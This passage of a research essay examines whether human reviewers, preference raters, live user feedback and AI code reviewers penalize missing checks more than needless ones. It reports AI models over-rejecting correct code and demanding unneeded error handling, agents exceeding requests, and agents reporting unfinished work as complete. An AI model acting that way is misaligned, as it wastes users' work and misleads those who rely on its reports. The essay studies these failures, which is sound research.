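| Testing | about 5% | "Test this with a blank nickname." | "These two tests do the same thing." |

The restructuring category is the closest measure of complaints about unnecessary code, since its keywords include "redundant", "unnecessary" and "dead-code". But they also include "maintainability" and "restructure", which could describe code that is all needed but badly arranged. A complaint about a missing check would probably be counted under features, security or testing, depending on the check. So reviewers may not object to unnecessary code more often than to missing code, even though restructuring comments outnumber testing comments by almost three to one.

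Haider and Zimmermann also compared merged and rejected pull requests. Testing comments made up 6.53% of the comments on rejected pull requests and 5.44% of those on merged ones, a statistically significant difference. This could mean that inadequate tests lead to rejection.

The evidence looks weaker in absolute numbers. The rejected pull requests had fewer comments overall, about 5.3 each against 6.0 for merged ones. That works out at roughly 0.35 testing comments per rejected pull request and 0.33 per merged one. Haider and Zimmermann also tested all twelve themes separately, both for individual comments and for whole pull requests, so about one of the 24 results would look significant by chance. They acknowledge that they didn't correct for this. Comments asking for reverts were also more common on rejected pull requests, and that difference narrowly missed significance (p ≈ 0.057), so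 the results for testing and reverts are closer than the labels "significant" and "not significant" suggest.

Documentation comments were more common on merged pull requests than on unmerged ones (12.97% against 10.05%). Reviewers may be more willing to ask for better documentation on patches they already intend to accept, so they can comment out of interest without penalizing the patch. At IBM, Fagan insisted that managers should never use inspection results to appraise programmers, so a recorded error led only to a correction.

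The comments also come from a small, unusual group of pull requests. Of the 33,596 that Haider and Zimmermann started with, fewer than a tenth had the inline comments they needed. Farrag removed comments written by bots, but Haider and Zimmermann don't mention doing so, so some of their "reviewers" may have been programs. The comments leave out any corrections that users typed to the agent before it submitted its work.

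### What gets a pull request rejected

People who close an agent's pull request usually don't explain why. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, read the discussions of 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of five agents and 109 from human developers. They found no stated reason in 67.9% of cases. The rate for human pull requests was only slightly lower, at 62.4%. Contributors sometimes closed their own pull requests the same day they opened them, so some unexplained closures didn't reflect a reviewer's judgment.

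Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, had earlier studied 92 rejected pull requests made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at bug fixes. Here are the reasons in the three studies that come closest to addition and omission errors, with the number of pull requests rejected for each group of reasons:

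| Study | Rejected agent pull requests | No clear reason | Too large, too complex or of no value | Buggy, breaking or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 | 69% | 15 | 6 |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 64% | 5 | 1 |
| Abujadallah and colleagues (bug fixes) | 306 | 49% | 0 | 20 |

In the first two studies, reasons related to doing too much outnumber bugs and breakages. In the study of bug fixes they don't appear at all. (Another 21 of those fixes failed automated checks, for reasons that could include either kind of error.)

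Part of the disagreement comes from the categories each study used. Nakashima and colleagues reused the list from Watanabe and colleagues, which includes excessive size, excessive complexity and lack of value but has no entry for a missing test or check. Abujadallah and colleagues created their labels as they read, and none of their 14 reasons concerns unnecessary code.

The type of task may also matter, because a bug fix follows a failure, and a previous failure can make inaction look worse. But a fix that leaves the bug in place fails at its whole purpose, which is much worse than lacking one check. The three studies include only 20 cases of doing too much and 27 of buggy, breaking or incomplete work, too few to show which error reviewers punish more.

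The reasons reviewers give for rejecting patches may also understate their objections to surplus code. A reviewer can ask for a missing test in one sentence, but explaining which parts of a bloated patch are unnecessary takes longer, so a busy maintainer may close it without comment. Nobody has checked whether patches closed without comment contain more surplus code than those closed with an explanation.

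A pull request can be too large even if all of its code is needed. One maintainer in the study by Watanabe and colleagues closed a large pull request in favor of smaller, more focused ones that would be easier to review. A contributor in the later study apologized for the size of a pull request and promised to split it up. In both cases, all of the code might still have been submitted eventually, in smaller pull requests.

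Unnecessary code could still lower a patch's chance of acceptance by making it longer, even if reviewers don't notice each addition. Farrag cites two studies in which larger changes by agents were less likely to be merged, and one of them found this for every agent it examined. If this is partly because reviewers are reluctant to read long patches, each needless check slightly lowers the chance of acceptance, which would partly offset a low rate of noticing such checks. But larger patches also tend to be for harder tasks, so it isn't clear how much of the effect comes from length itself.

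Reviewers don't always penalize agents for omissions either. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues inspected 364 merged pull requests by agents in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026). In 28 of them the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 28 a reviewer added commits before merging. These interventions commonly addressed missing tests and problems with automated checks or local conventions, and less often the core of the change. If a company rewarded an agent whenever a project merged its work, the agent would get full credit for a patch whose tests a reviewer had written.

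Peralta and colleagues also examined 353 rejections and found clear evidence that the agent had failed in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% resulted from circumstances such as duplicate work or inactivity, and the rest had no visible explanation. Penalizing agents for rejections would therefore punish them for many things unrelated to their code. This would slow learning, but it wouldn't by itself push agents toward adding or omitting checks.

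### When maintainers review patches that pass the tests

In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, avoided the problem of silent closures by asking reviewers to give reasons. Four maintainers of the open-source projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for faulty tasks. The maintainers didn't know which patches came from an AI. They would have refused to merge about half of the AI patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions.

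Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. The patch failed to solve the problem or contained bugs, it broke other code, or it was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose, but many attempts went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. GPT-5 did substantially worse on quality than the Anthropic models.

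Maintainers reject patches for faults that tests don't detect, including verbosity. The number of rejections due to surplus code is unclear, because the quality category also covers patches that broke a naming rule or were written in an unusual style.

The study also doesn't allow a comparison between additions and omissions. METR asked the maintainers to disregard missing tests because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. That was fair to the agents, but it removed the penalty for a common kind of omission. In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), staff did count missing tests. They scored agents' work on five kinds of failure. Inadequate tests and inadequate documentation were separate kinds, while verbosity was grouped with brittle or hard-to-read code. A patch had to avoid all five to count as ready to merge, so inadequate tests and verbosity bad enough to block merging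 carried the same penalty, provided that the reviewer noticed them.

The maintainers' decisions varied a lot. METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. They rated these patches about 90% ready on average, so they probably rejected many over small problems. Some may have been *false rejections*, in which a reviewer faults correct work, and others may reflect standards that had changed since the original merge.

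The figure of one half also comes from older agents, as the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026 because it had become increasingly contaminated, according to the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

### Why comment counts can't measure a penalty

Suppose an agent's last hundred patches omit 10 necessary checks and add 400 needless ones. Reviewers comment on 8 of the missing checks and 40 of the needless ones, or 80% and 10% respectively. Comparing only the number of comments would wrongly suggest that reviewers object more to additions than omissions, because the needless checks received five times as many comments.

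If reviewers penalize agents more for missing checks than for unnecessary ones, an agent that has learned to avoid omissions will leave reviewers few to find and plenty of surplus code to complain about. Frequent complaints about bloated patches are therefore compatible with a grader that is much harder on omissions.

Researchers can calculate how often reviewers catch each kind of error only if they know how many errors of that kind were present. Fagan calculated an inspection's efficiency by dividing the errors it found by all the errors present at the start, a total he learned later as testing and use exposed the rest. In the Aetna project, inspectors found 38 errors per thousand statements and unit tests found another 8. Nobody found any more in acceptance testing or six months of use, so the inspections had caught 82%.

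This method works badly for unnecessary checks. If inspectors overlook a missing check, the program may later crash, which adds the error to the count of those they missed. An unnecessary check will probably never cause a failure, so nobody will count it as overlooked. Inspectors who missed nearly all the unnecessary checks could therefore appear to have found every one.

Omissions are also hard to count from the pull request alone. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects, looking for work without matching evidence of verification, such as a changed function without a related test. The study's tool, which relies partly on a language model, reported these gaps less often for agents, by 3.3 to 13.3 percentage points depending on the type of evidence. If that is right, reviewers have fewer omissions to notice in agents' work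 than in people's, and raw comment counts would make reviewers look more tolerant of agents' omissions than they are.

But the tool agreed with human labels only 4% to 60% of the time, short of the 80% that Dautovi and Wu required. The two people who labeled the test cases agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict, scoring 0.154 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nobody can calculate what share of a pull request's omissions a reviewer caught if trained raters can't agree on what the pull request lacks.

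### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers can avoid this counting problem by planting the errors themselves. The simplest design would show reviewers a sound patch with either one necessary check removed or one unnecessary check added. A better design would use the same two patches, one with a check and one without, in two versions of a program that differ only in whether the check is needed.

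Take the greeting function again. In one version of the website, members may leave their nickname blank. In the other, the database guarantees that every member has one. Reviewers receive a patch that either checks for a blank nickname or doesn't:

| | Nickname may be blank | Database guarantees a nickname |
|---|---|---|
| Patch includes the check | Correct | Addition error |
| Patch lacks the check | Omission error | Correct |

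The same patches appear in both columns, so reviewers can't tell a correct patch from a faulty one by its length or style and have to find out what the program needs. The ParanoiaEval tasks, which also come in pairs that differ by a single fact, would be a good starting point.

Suppose reviewers accept 70% of the correct patches in each column, 45% of the patches that omit a needed check and 65% of those that add an unnecessary one. The penalty is then 25 percentage points for the omission and 5 for the addition. The 20-point gap equals the difference between the row totals, which are 135 for patches with the check and 115 for patches without it. If reviewers penalized both errors equally, they would accept patches with and without the check equally often on average across the two columns.

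Such a gap wouldn't by itself show that reviewers penalize missing checks out of proportion to the damage they do. If a missing check does ten times as much damage as a needless one, penalizing it only five times as heavily is too hard on the needless check. Researchers would need a separate estimate of the damage, perhaps from the hours engineers spend dealing with each error. They could also choose omissions with mild effects, such as a garbled line in a log, so that the two errors do about equal harm.

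Each reviewer should see only one version of each task, because two patches that differ by a single check would reveal what the experiment is testing. METR found no sign that its maintainers became harsher or more lenient when they reviewed several solutions to the same problem, but those solutions came from different models. The planted errors should also appear among ordinary patches, and reviewers should have access to the whole project and about their usual amount of time.

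After the first decision, researchers would point out the planted error and ask each reviewer to decide again. If reviewers then penalize missing and unnecessary checks equally, they had only noticed missing checks more often. If they still penalize missing checks more, they also consider them more serious. Written comments would help distinguish reviewers who overlooked an error from those who saw it and let it pass, but researchers would have to ask about errors that reviewers noticed and didn't mention.

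The study would have to be fairly large because reviewers are inconsistent. With the acceptance rates above, researchers would need about 175 reviews for each of the four combinations to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point gap. The total of 700 is about twice the number METR collected. The study would need more reviews if only a few people did them, and about four times as many to detect a 10-point gap.

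The same design could test the predictions from research on omission bias. Researchers would vary whether the missing check belongs in new or old code, and whether they describe the same patch as a bug fix or a new feature.

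## What human ratings reward

Pull request decisions are slow to collect and hard to interpret, so companies often use preference training instead. Raters pick the better of two responses and don't have to give a reason. A rater who picks the longer of two patches may have noticed that the shorter one lacks a check, or may just think longer patches look more thorough.

### How a choice becomes a reward

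Developers usually fit the reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the gap between two scores, R_A and R_B, into the chance that a rater prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Equal scores give 50%. Rearranging the formula shows that the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the raters' odds:

R_A − R_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

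If 55% of raters prefer the greeting function with the needless guard to the same function without it, the guard is worth about 0.2 points of reward. Every rater could lean slightly toward the guard, or one rater in ten could always pick it while the other nine never notice it and choose at random. The reward is the same either way, because the formula uses only how often raters chose each version.

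Training can turn this narrow majority into a nearly universal habit. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model's original behavior, with a setting λ that controls its strength, so that training maximizes the average of:

R − λ · ln(new probability / old probability)

At the optimum, the model's odds of adding the guard are its old odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/λ. If λ were 1, a model that began by adding the guard half the time would end up adding it 55% of the time, just like the raters. In practice λ is much smaller. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, used 0.04 in their standard training and 0.12 when they wanted to keep the model closer to its starting point. For a model that starts at 50%, those settings give:

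| Raters who prefer the guard | Model adds it (λ = 0.12) | Model adds it (λ = 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 16% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 66% | 88% |
| 55% | 84% | 99% |
| 60% | 97% | over 99.9% |

These figures assume that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly and that training reaches the optimum. Real training falls short of both, but its effect is in the same direction. Training doesn't inherently favor additions, so if only 45% of raters like the guard, the same process nearly eliminates it.

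### Early evidence from summaries and answers

The early research on whether raters favor fuller responses used text rather than code, and models that are now very old. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons between pairs of summaries. Other raters then scored the results for coverage (how much of the post's important information the summary included), accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Models trained on human feedback beat models that had only imitated human summaries on all four, with the biggest improvement in coverage.

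The models' summaries had also become longer. Differences in length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its imitation-trained counterpart. After adjusting for length, raters still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

An emphasis on coverage was reasonable for this task. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who can't read the original, so a missing fact is a failure. They also aimed for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), so every needless phrase took space from something useful. A patch has no such limit, so an agent can add a check without leaving anything else out.

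One of their tests came close to measuring how a reward model treats unnecessary material. Raters made small edits to improve summaries, and the reward model and a separate group of people compared the versions before and after. Across all edits, people preferred the improved version 84.1% of the time and the larger reward model 82.8%. For edits that shortened the summary, the rate fell a little for people, to 76.4%, and much more for the reward model, to 62.6%. Some of the drop may be because the shortening edits were less obvious improvements.

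Singhal and colleagues later found that length could account for most of what this kind of training achieved. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences and compared the results with the same models before reinforcement learning. They also ran the training with a reward that depended only on length. Language models playing the part of human raters judged the answers:

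| Preference data | Average tokens, before → after | Reward gain not explained by length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (pairs generated by a model) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The human raters preferred longer answers only slightly, but the reward models favored them much more strongly, with a correlation between reward and length of 0.72 on WebGPT. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers no longer won more often, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where chance is 50%. The model had apparently learned little from the raters except that longer was better. Another change to the training roughly halved the correlation without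 reducing accuracy, so a reward model doesn't have to depend so heavily on length.

Length explained less of the improvement on the technical answers, which are the closest of the three to coding, possibly because those answers were already near the maximum length when training began. Human raters cannot be the whole explanation for the length effect, since it also appeared on RLCD, where no person had compared the responses.

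### A taste for length or a penalty for omission?

Raters may prefer a longer response because they like length, even when the extra text adds nothing, or because they penalize the shorter one for omitting something the reader needs. Longer responses usually cover more, so both motives usually lead to the same choice, and ordinary preference data can't distinguish them. Only raters who like length would reward a check they knew was useless. Raters who penalize omissions might still reward a useless check if they couldn't tell whether the code needed it.

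In the length experiment, the judges weren't simply choosing longer text. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also took eight answers to each question from the original model and kept the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that training for length, while penalizing drift from the original model, may have taught the model to write more descriptive answers. But the judges were language models, and people may choose differently.

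Instructions to raters can reduce the effect of length. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), raters imagined that each summary had a word budget equal to its own length, and said which summary had used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on their judgments. However, the instruction would have suppressed both motives, because it told raters to forgive a short summary for leaving things out. The study also had no comparison group without the instruction.

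Researchers could use padding to separate a preference for length from a penalty for omission more cleanly. They could show raters a complete patch alongside the same patch with useless lines added. If raters prefer the padded version, they favor length. To measure the penalty for omission, the researchers would remove a necessary check from the complete patch and add enough harmless lines to restore its length.

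Another approach is to ask raters what is wrong with a response instead of which response is better. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), raters marked irrelevant or repetitive passages, false or unsupported statements, and missing information in answers to factual questions. In one illustration, a model asked to name the three most common gases in the atmosphere begins by explaining what an atmosphere is, then gives carbon dioxide as the third gas and never mentions argon. A rater can mark the opening as irrelevant and argon as missing, while a choice between two answers would record neither error.

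Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and combined them:

reward = w₁ · relevance + w₂ · accuracy + w₃ · completeness − drift penalty

The penalty for additions is set by w₁ and the penalty for omissions by w₃, so a developer can see and change both. An ordinary reward model also weighs the two errors against each other, but nobody chooses its weights and they are hard to determine. The full penalty here also depends on how often each error is scored. The relevance model scored every part of a sentence, while the completeness model scored the answer once, at the end, so an answer with ten irrelevant phrases could lose relevance points ten times.

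This method outperformed ordinary preference training on all three kinds of error. Raters also agreed more often about specific errors than about which answer was better overall. But each question came with passages containing the facts needed to answer it, so raters could check an answer against them and point to the sentence it had missed. Code reviewers often have no comparable reference to check against.

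### Programmers' tastes differ

Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, collected ratings from 73 expert programmers on 2,944 pairs of short Python programs. The two programs in a pair did the same job but differed in one respect: how many comments they had, how far they were split into functions, how readable they were, or how efficiently they used time and memory. (The study calls efficiency "complexity", but the term doesn't refer to the amount of code.) Three experts rated each pair on a six-point scale, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other, with no neutral option.

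Comments are the closest of these to defensive elaboration. In one pair of programs that calculate Fibonacci numbers, one has comments explaining nearly every line, including one above `return 0` saying that the program returns 0. Experts disagreed about comments more than about anything else. Two experts rating the same pair differed by an average of 1.93 points, compared with the 1.94 expected if they had picked points on the scale at random.

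These divided ratings don't support the idea that programmers generally reward extra explanation. But a reward model trained on them would still have to score one version higher, and training could turn even a 52–48 split into a strong tendency. Developers would then get the same level of commenting whether they preferred sparse or heavy comments.

Mokhova and colleagues started with sparsely commented programs and had a small language model, CodeGemma-7B, write the heavily commented versions. Experts who gave these versions low ratings may have disliked that model's comments in particular, and might have welcomed better ones.

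Language models' ratings often differed from the experts'. Most of the five models in this comparison used the ends of the scale far more than people did. GPT-5-mini's ratings were spread much like the experts', but they differed from the experts' average by 1.85 points on individual pairs and by 2.31 on comments. A company that checked only whether a model's ratings looked humanlike overall would not notice these errors.

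Models' stated preferences also predicted their choices poorly. Mokhova and colleagues asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as minimal and extensive commenting, and then, in a new conversation, between programs that fitted those descriptions. GPT-5-mini chose the program that matched its stated preference only 25% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 27%, and Gemini 3 Flash 35%. Random choices would have matched half the time. Some smaller models scored 80% or more, but mostly because they kept choosing the option in the same position. All these models are much less capable than the best of late 2026, but the result is still a reason to test a model judge on actual code before trusting its stated preference for concise work.

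Both programs in each pair were meant to work, so the experts never had to weigh a missing check against a needless one.

### What users complain about

Complaints during real work might show which errors bother people more. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects records of coding-agent sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. The collection, first released in April 2026, had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September. In sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%.

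A language model identified the pushback and sorted it into corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work. These categories describe the user's reaction rather than the agent's mistake. "Undo that" could refer to an unnecessary check or a broken feature, and "it's still crashing" could mean a check is missing or wrong. So the 45.7% can't be divided into complaints about missing work and about unrequested work.

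The classifier's instructions also treat requests to add tests differently from requests to skip them. They give "good, also add unit tests" as an example of a user moving on normally, but "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, which counts as pushback. A polite request for missing tests therefore doesn't count, though a blunter "you missed the tests" probably would. The total is approximate, because the classifier's judgments of whether a message was pushback at all matched human labels on only 79% of a test sample.

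In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the best available estimate of how many complaints concern unrequested work. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of visible pushback in 20,574 sessions, including some from SWE-chat, and to label what the agent had done wrong. An episode could have more than one label. In 10.2% of episodes, or about 1,640, the agent had gone beyond the request, for instance by editing code when the user had only asked a question.

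Missing work has no matching label, and complaints about it fall under several others. In one session, an agent said all ten parts of a task were complete, but the user then found that the database lacked a column the feature needed. Tang and colleagues classed this as inaccurate reporting, which made up 22.6% of episodes. Skipping a step the user had required would count as violating an instruction, the largest category at 38.3%.

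The 10.2% also excludes some complaints about unnecessary work. When users asked for minimal scripts, some agents added checks for unusual cases in data that the program had already validated. This is nearly identical to the addition error in the greeting function, but Tang and colleagues classified it as a violated instruction. Their category for misread requests, at 27%, includes both overly elaborate and overly simple solutions.

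The language model first proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass removed nearly half because the logs didn't support them. In about 2,060 of the removed episodes, an agent did something the user hadn't requested and the user didn't visibly object. That is more than the number of complaints about overreach, and the true number of such cases must be much higher, because the model was told to record only cases with pushback in the first pass. This is consistent with users letting many additions through. But the second pass also removed about 4,900 claims that an agent hadn't done what the user asked, since the agent might have done the work outside the recorded conversation. Some of those were probably real omissions, so the filtering may have hidden more omissions than additions.

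Between February 2025 and April 2026, users complained less often per turn, and a shrinking share of their complaints concerned overreach. The resulting drop in overreach complaints is evidence against the idea that training was steadily making agents overreach more, though users may also have been reading less of what agents wrote.

Users can also object to additions silently, by deleting them. In SWE-chat, only 59.4% of the code that agents wrote ended up in users' commits, the versions they saved to the project. Users chose not to keep most of the rest. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 of these deletions and found that 92 didn't reappear in the commit in any form. Some of the deleted code was surely needless, but some was wrong or belonged to an approach the user had abandoned.

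### Training on live behavior

Deletions and complaints can also be used directly to train an agent. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor does this with Composer, its coding agent. The company releases a version of the model to users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it again. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens. In a trial against the previous version, users kept the new version's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

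Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Many errors take longer than that to cause trouble, so the reward depends on what a user can notice in a short time. Here is how the two errors would probably fare:

| Error | What the user sees within an hour | Likely effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check for a common input | The program crashes | Lower, after a complaint or a deleted edit |
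| Missing check for a rare input | Nothing unusual | None |
| Needless check that the user reads | Extra lines | Lower if the user objects or deletes them |
| Needless check that the user skims past | Nothing unusual | None |

This kind of feedback could push an agent toward too many checks or too few. Suppose, as before, that a missing check does 10 times as much harm as a needless one. The agent should then ideally add a check whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 9%. Suppose also that users notice 20% of needless checks. If missing checks cause a crash within the hour 80% of the time, feedback rewards adding a check whenever the chance of needing it exceeds 2.4%. If they cause one only 5% of the time, that threshold rises to about 29%. Live feedback would therefore encourage too many checks against common problems and too few against rare ones, such as the blank fields that took down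 Google's service.

The way users review edits may make unnecessary checks easier to penalize than missing ones. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 Microsoft developers using Cursor's agent, gives an example in which a developer spots and rejects one wrongly changed function call, then reviews five others. A developer can also reject an unnecessary check with one click. A missing check doesn't appear in the editor, so the developer has to think of it and ask for it.

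The simplified reward that Jackson and colleagues published for Cursor's Tab model is even more lopsided. Like the reward that led Composer to put off risky edits, it has no penalty for failing to suggest useful code.

Longer tasks may again change how heavily reviewers penalize missing checks relative to unnecessary ones. Jackson and colleagues expect users to check on agents only every few hours and to judge the complete result rather than each edit. A user who returns to a finished feature will try it and notice if it crashes, but is less likely to read every guard clause.

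Very little public data on how people rate agents' work separates omissions from additions. Cursor presumably has records of far more reactions than any academic study, but it has published only overall changes like those above. If researchers labeled 600 randomly chosen complaints from the public SWE-chat data as being about missing work, unrequested work or neither, they could estimate each share to within about four percentage points. They would also need to count the errors that nobody complained about, which means reading the code as well as the conversation.

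## When models review code

Coding agents write code faster than people can read it, so many teams now have a model reviewer check each patch. *The End of Code Review* proposes that an agent's approval should be enough to merge most changes, with people deciding only on the risky ones. Model reviewers' verdicts can also serve as rewards in training, so it matters whether they penalize missing code more than surplus code.

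### A test with correct and buggy versions

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models over 700 short Python tasks, each with a correct version and a buggy one. Most tasks came from HumanEval and MBPP, two standard collections of programming problems, and 40 came from QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known defects. The models received a written requirement and one version of the code, and had to judge whether the code met the requirement without being able to run it.

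Jin and Chen used three prompts. One asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a short explanation, and the most detailed asked for an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no. The table compares the yes-or-no prompt with the most detailed one. A *false acceptance* means the reviewer passed defective code.

| Model | False rejections, HumanEval | False acceptances, HumanEval | False rejections, MBPP | False acceptances, MBPP |
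|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% | 35.9% → 87.9% | 3.7% → about 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 5.5% | 34.7% → 39.6% | 10.3% → 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 0.6% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 6.6% → 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.1% | 74.7% → 88.2% | 3.6% → 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 4.9% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 5.3% → 4.3% |

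With the detailed prompt, GPT-4o caught four more buggy programs on HumanEval but rejected 77 more correct ones (120 instead of 43). That is about 19 extra false rejections for each extra bug caught, in an experiment where half the programs had bugs. If only one submission in ten had a bug, the same rates would produce about 173. The detailed prompt would then be worth using only if a missed bug did at least 173 times as much harm as a false rejection.

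GPT-4o was the extreme case. Gemini and Claude shifted by 10 points or less on both collections, and all five models are now old.

The instructions to explain and repair faults probably caused the extra false rejections by biasing the model toward finding faults. More careful thought is a less likely cause, because the prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model like GPT-4o answered yes or no before writing any explanation. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found that weaker reviewers made far fewer false rejections when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that the position of the reasoning mattered more than the instruction to reason.

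### The reasons for rejecting correct code

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed that the logic was wrong or a step was missing, often without giving an input that would show the failure. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that wasn't in the task, 13.2% on a supposed boundary error (such as < where the code needed ≤), and 11.7% on a misreading of the task.

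Two categories come closest to demanding a needless check. One is worry about extreme inputs, and the other is speculation about crashes, such as from a `None` that would never occur. Together with six other categories, including complaints about speed and style, they make up the remaining 12.8% of false rejections, so at most about one in eight were explicitly about an unlikely input or an imagined crash.

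This may understate the demand for extra code. An invented requirement could be a demand for input validation, and a claim that a step is missing is a complaint about an omission, but Jin and Chen didn't count these separately. Even so, the models often misjudged what the code did, so excessive caution doesn't look like their main fault.

Farrag (2026) describes a clearer case of excessive caution in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* In a 2024 study, Tong and Zhang found that a model graded partially correct code too strictly because it demanded unnecessary error handling, one of several failure patterns they identified.

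The question in Jin and Chen's prompts, "Does the code satisfy the requirement?", also creates an asymmetry unrelated to any model's preferences. A perfect reviewer should still say yes to a program with a guard that never runs, because the guard breaks no requirement. The reviewer would therefore reject a program for missing a necessary check but not for including a needless one.

But a high rate of false rejection doesn't by itself show that a model penalizes missing and unnecessary checks differently. If GPT-4o rejects 73% of correct programs whether or not they contain an unnecessary check, an agent gains nothing by adding one. Jin and Chen didn't compare correct programs with and without unnecessary code.

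The labels for the bugs in Jin and Chen's programs include "missing logic" and "excess logic". Jin and Chen don't report how often models accepted programs with each kind, so their results can't show which kind models overlook more. Among the buggy programs that models correctly rejected, the models' explanations named the right type for 81% of the missing-logic bugs but a wrong type for 55% of the excess-logic bugs.

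Models may tend to describe any fault as something missing. In one example, a function that should count a number's digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model correctly rejected the function but described the digit-counting logic as missing, when only one value was wrong. An agent that took this explanation literally might write new logic when it only had to change a number. These excess-logic bugs all made a program misbehave, so they are weak evidence of how models judge unnecessary code that does no harm.

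### Newer reviewers

Farrag repeated the experiment in November 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, using the original programs and prompts. With the original scoring, the detailed prompt raised false rejections from 14.9% to 20.3%. In Jin and Chen's study, the average had risen from 41.9% to 60.7%, a similar proportional increase from a much higher starting rate.

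Some of the remaining rejections were correct. Farrag found that the published checks for MBPP never ran, because the code defined them but didn't call them. Counterexamples later showed that 79 supposedly correct programs that had passed Farrag's own audit failed on valid inputs. With corrected labels, asking reviewers for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections only from 3.7% to 5.9%, and they accepted about 1% of buggy programs with either prompt. If 10 of every 100 submissions had bugs, the longer prompt would add about two false rejections per 100 submissions.

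Those rates depend on which checks count as necessary. In 29 of the programs, the only defect appeared at a numeric limit. If Farrag had counted these programs as correct, the corrected rates would have been 5.0% and 8.7%. Whether a program needs a guard against enormous numbers depends on whether it will receive them, and a short requirement may not make that clear. Some rejections that look fussy are disagreements about how likely the check is to be needed.

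Farrag also tested a reviewer that could run code, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-6.2 Astra, on the HumanEval programs. It accepted no buggy programs but still rejected 18.2% of those that had passed the audit. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews. In 168 of these it ran only its own rewrite of the program, and a successful run of the rewrite doesn't show that the original had a fault.

Mahmud found the same imbalance in hardware design. Twelve models reviewed 114 matched pairs of correct and buggy circuit descriptions and made more than five false rejections for every bug they missed.

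*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that AI reviewers were more likely to accept a wrong patch than to reject a correct one. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones.

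The bugs in these patches were harder to find, because patches with obvious faults would have failed the original tests. The prompt was also more lenient, with instructions to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat remarks about complexity or style as feedback. Reviewers described the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch.

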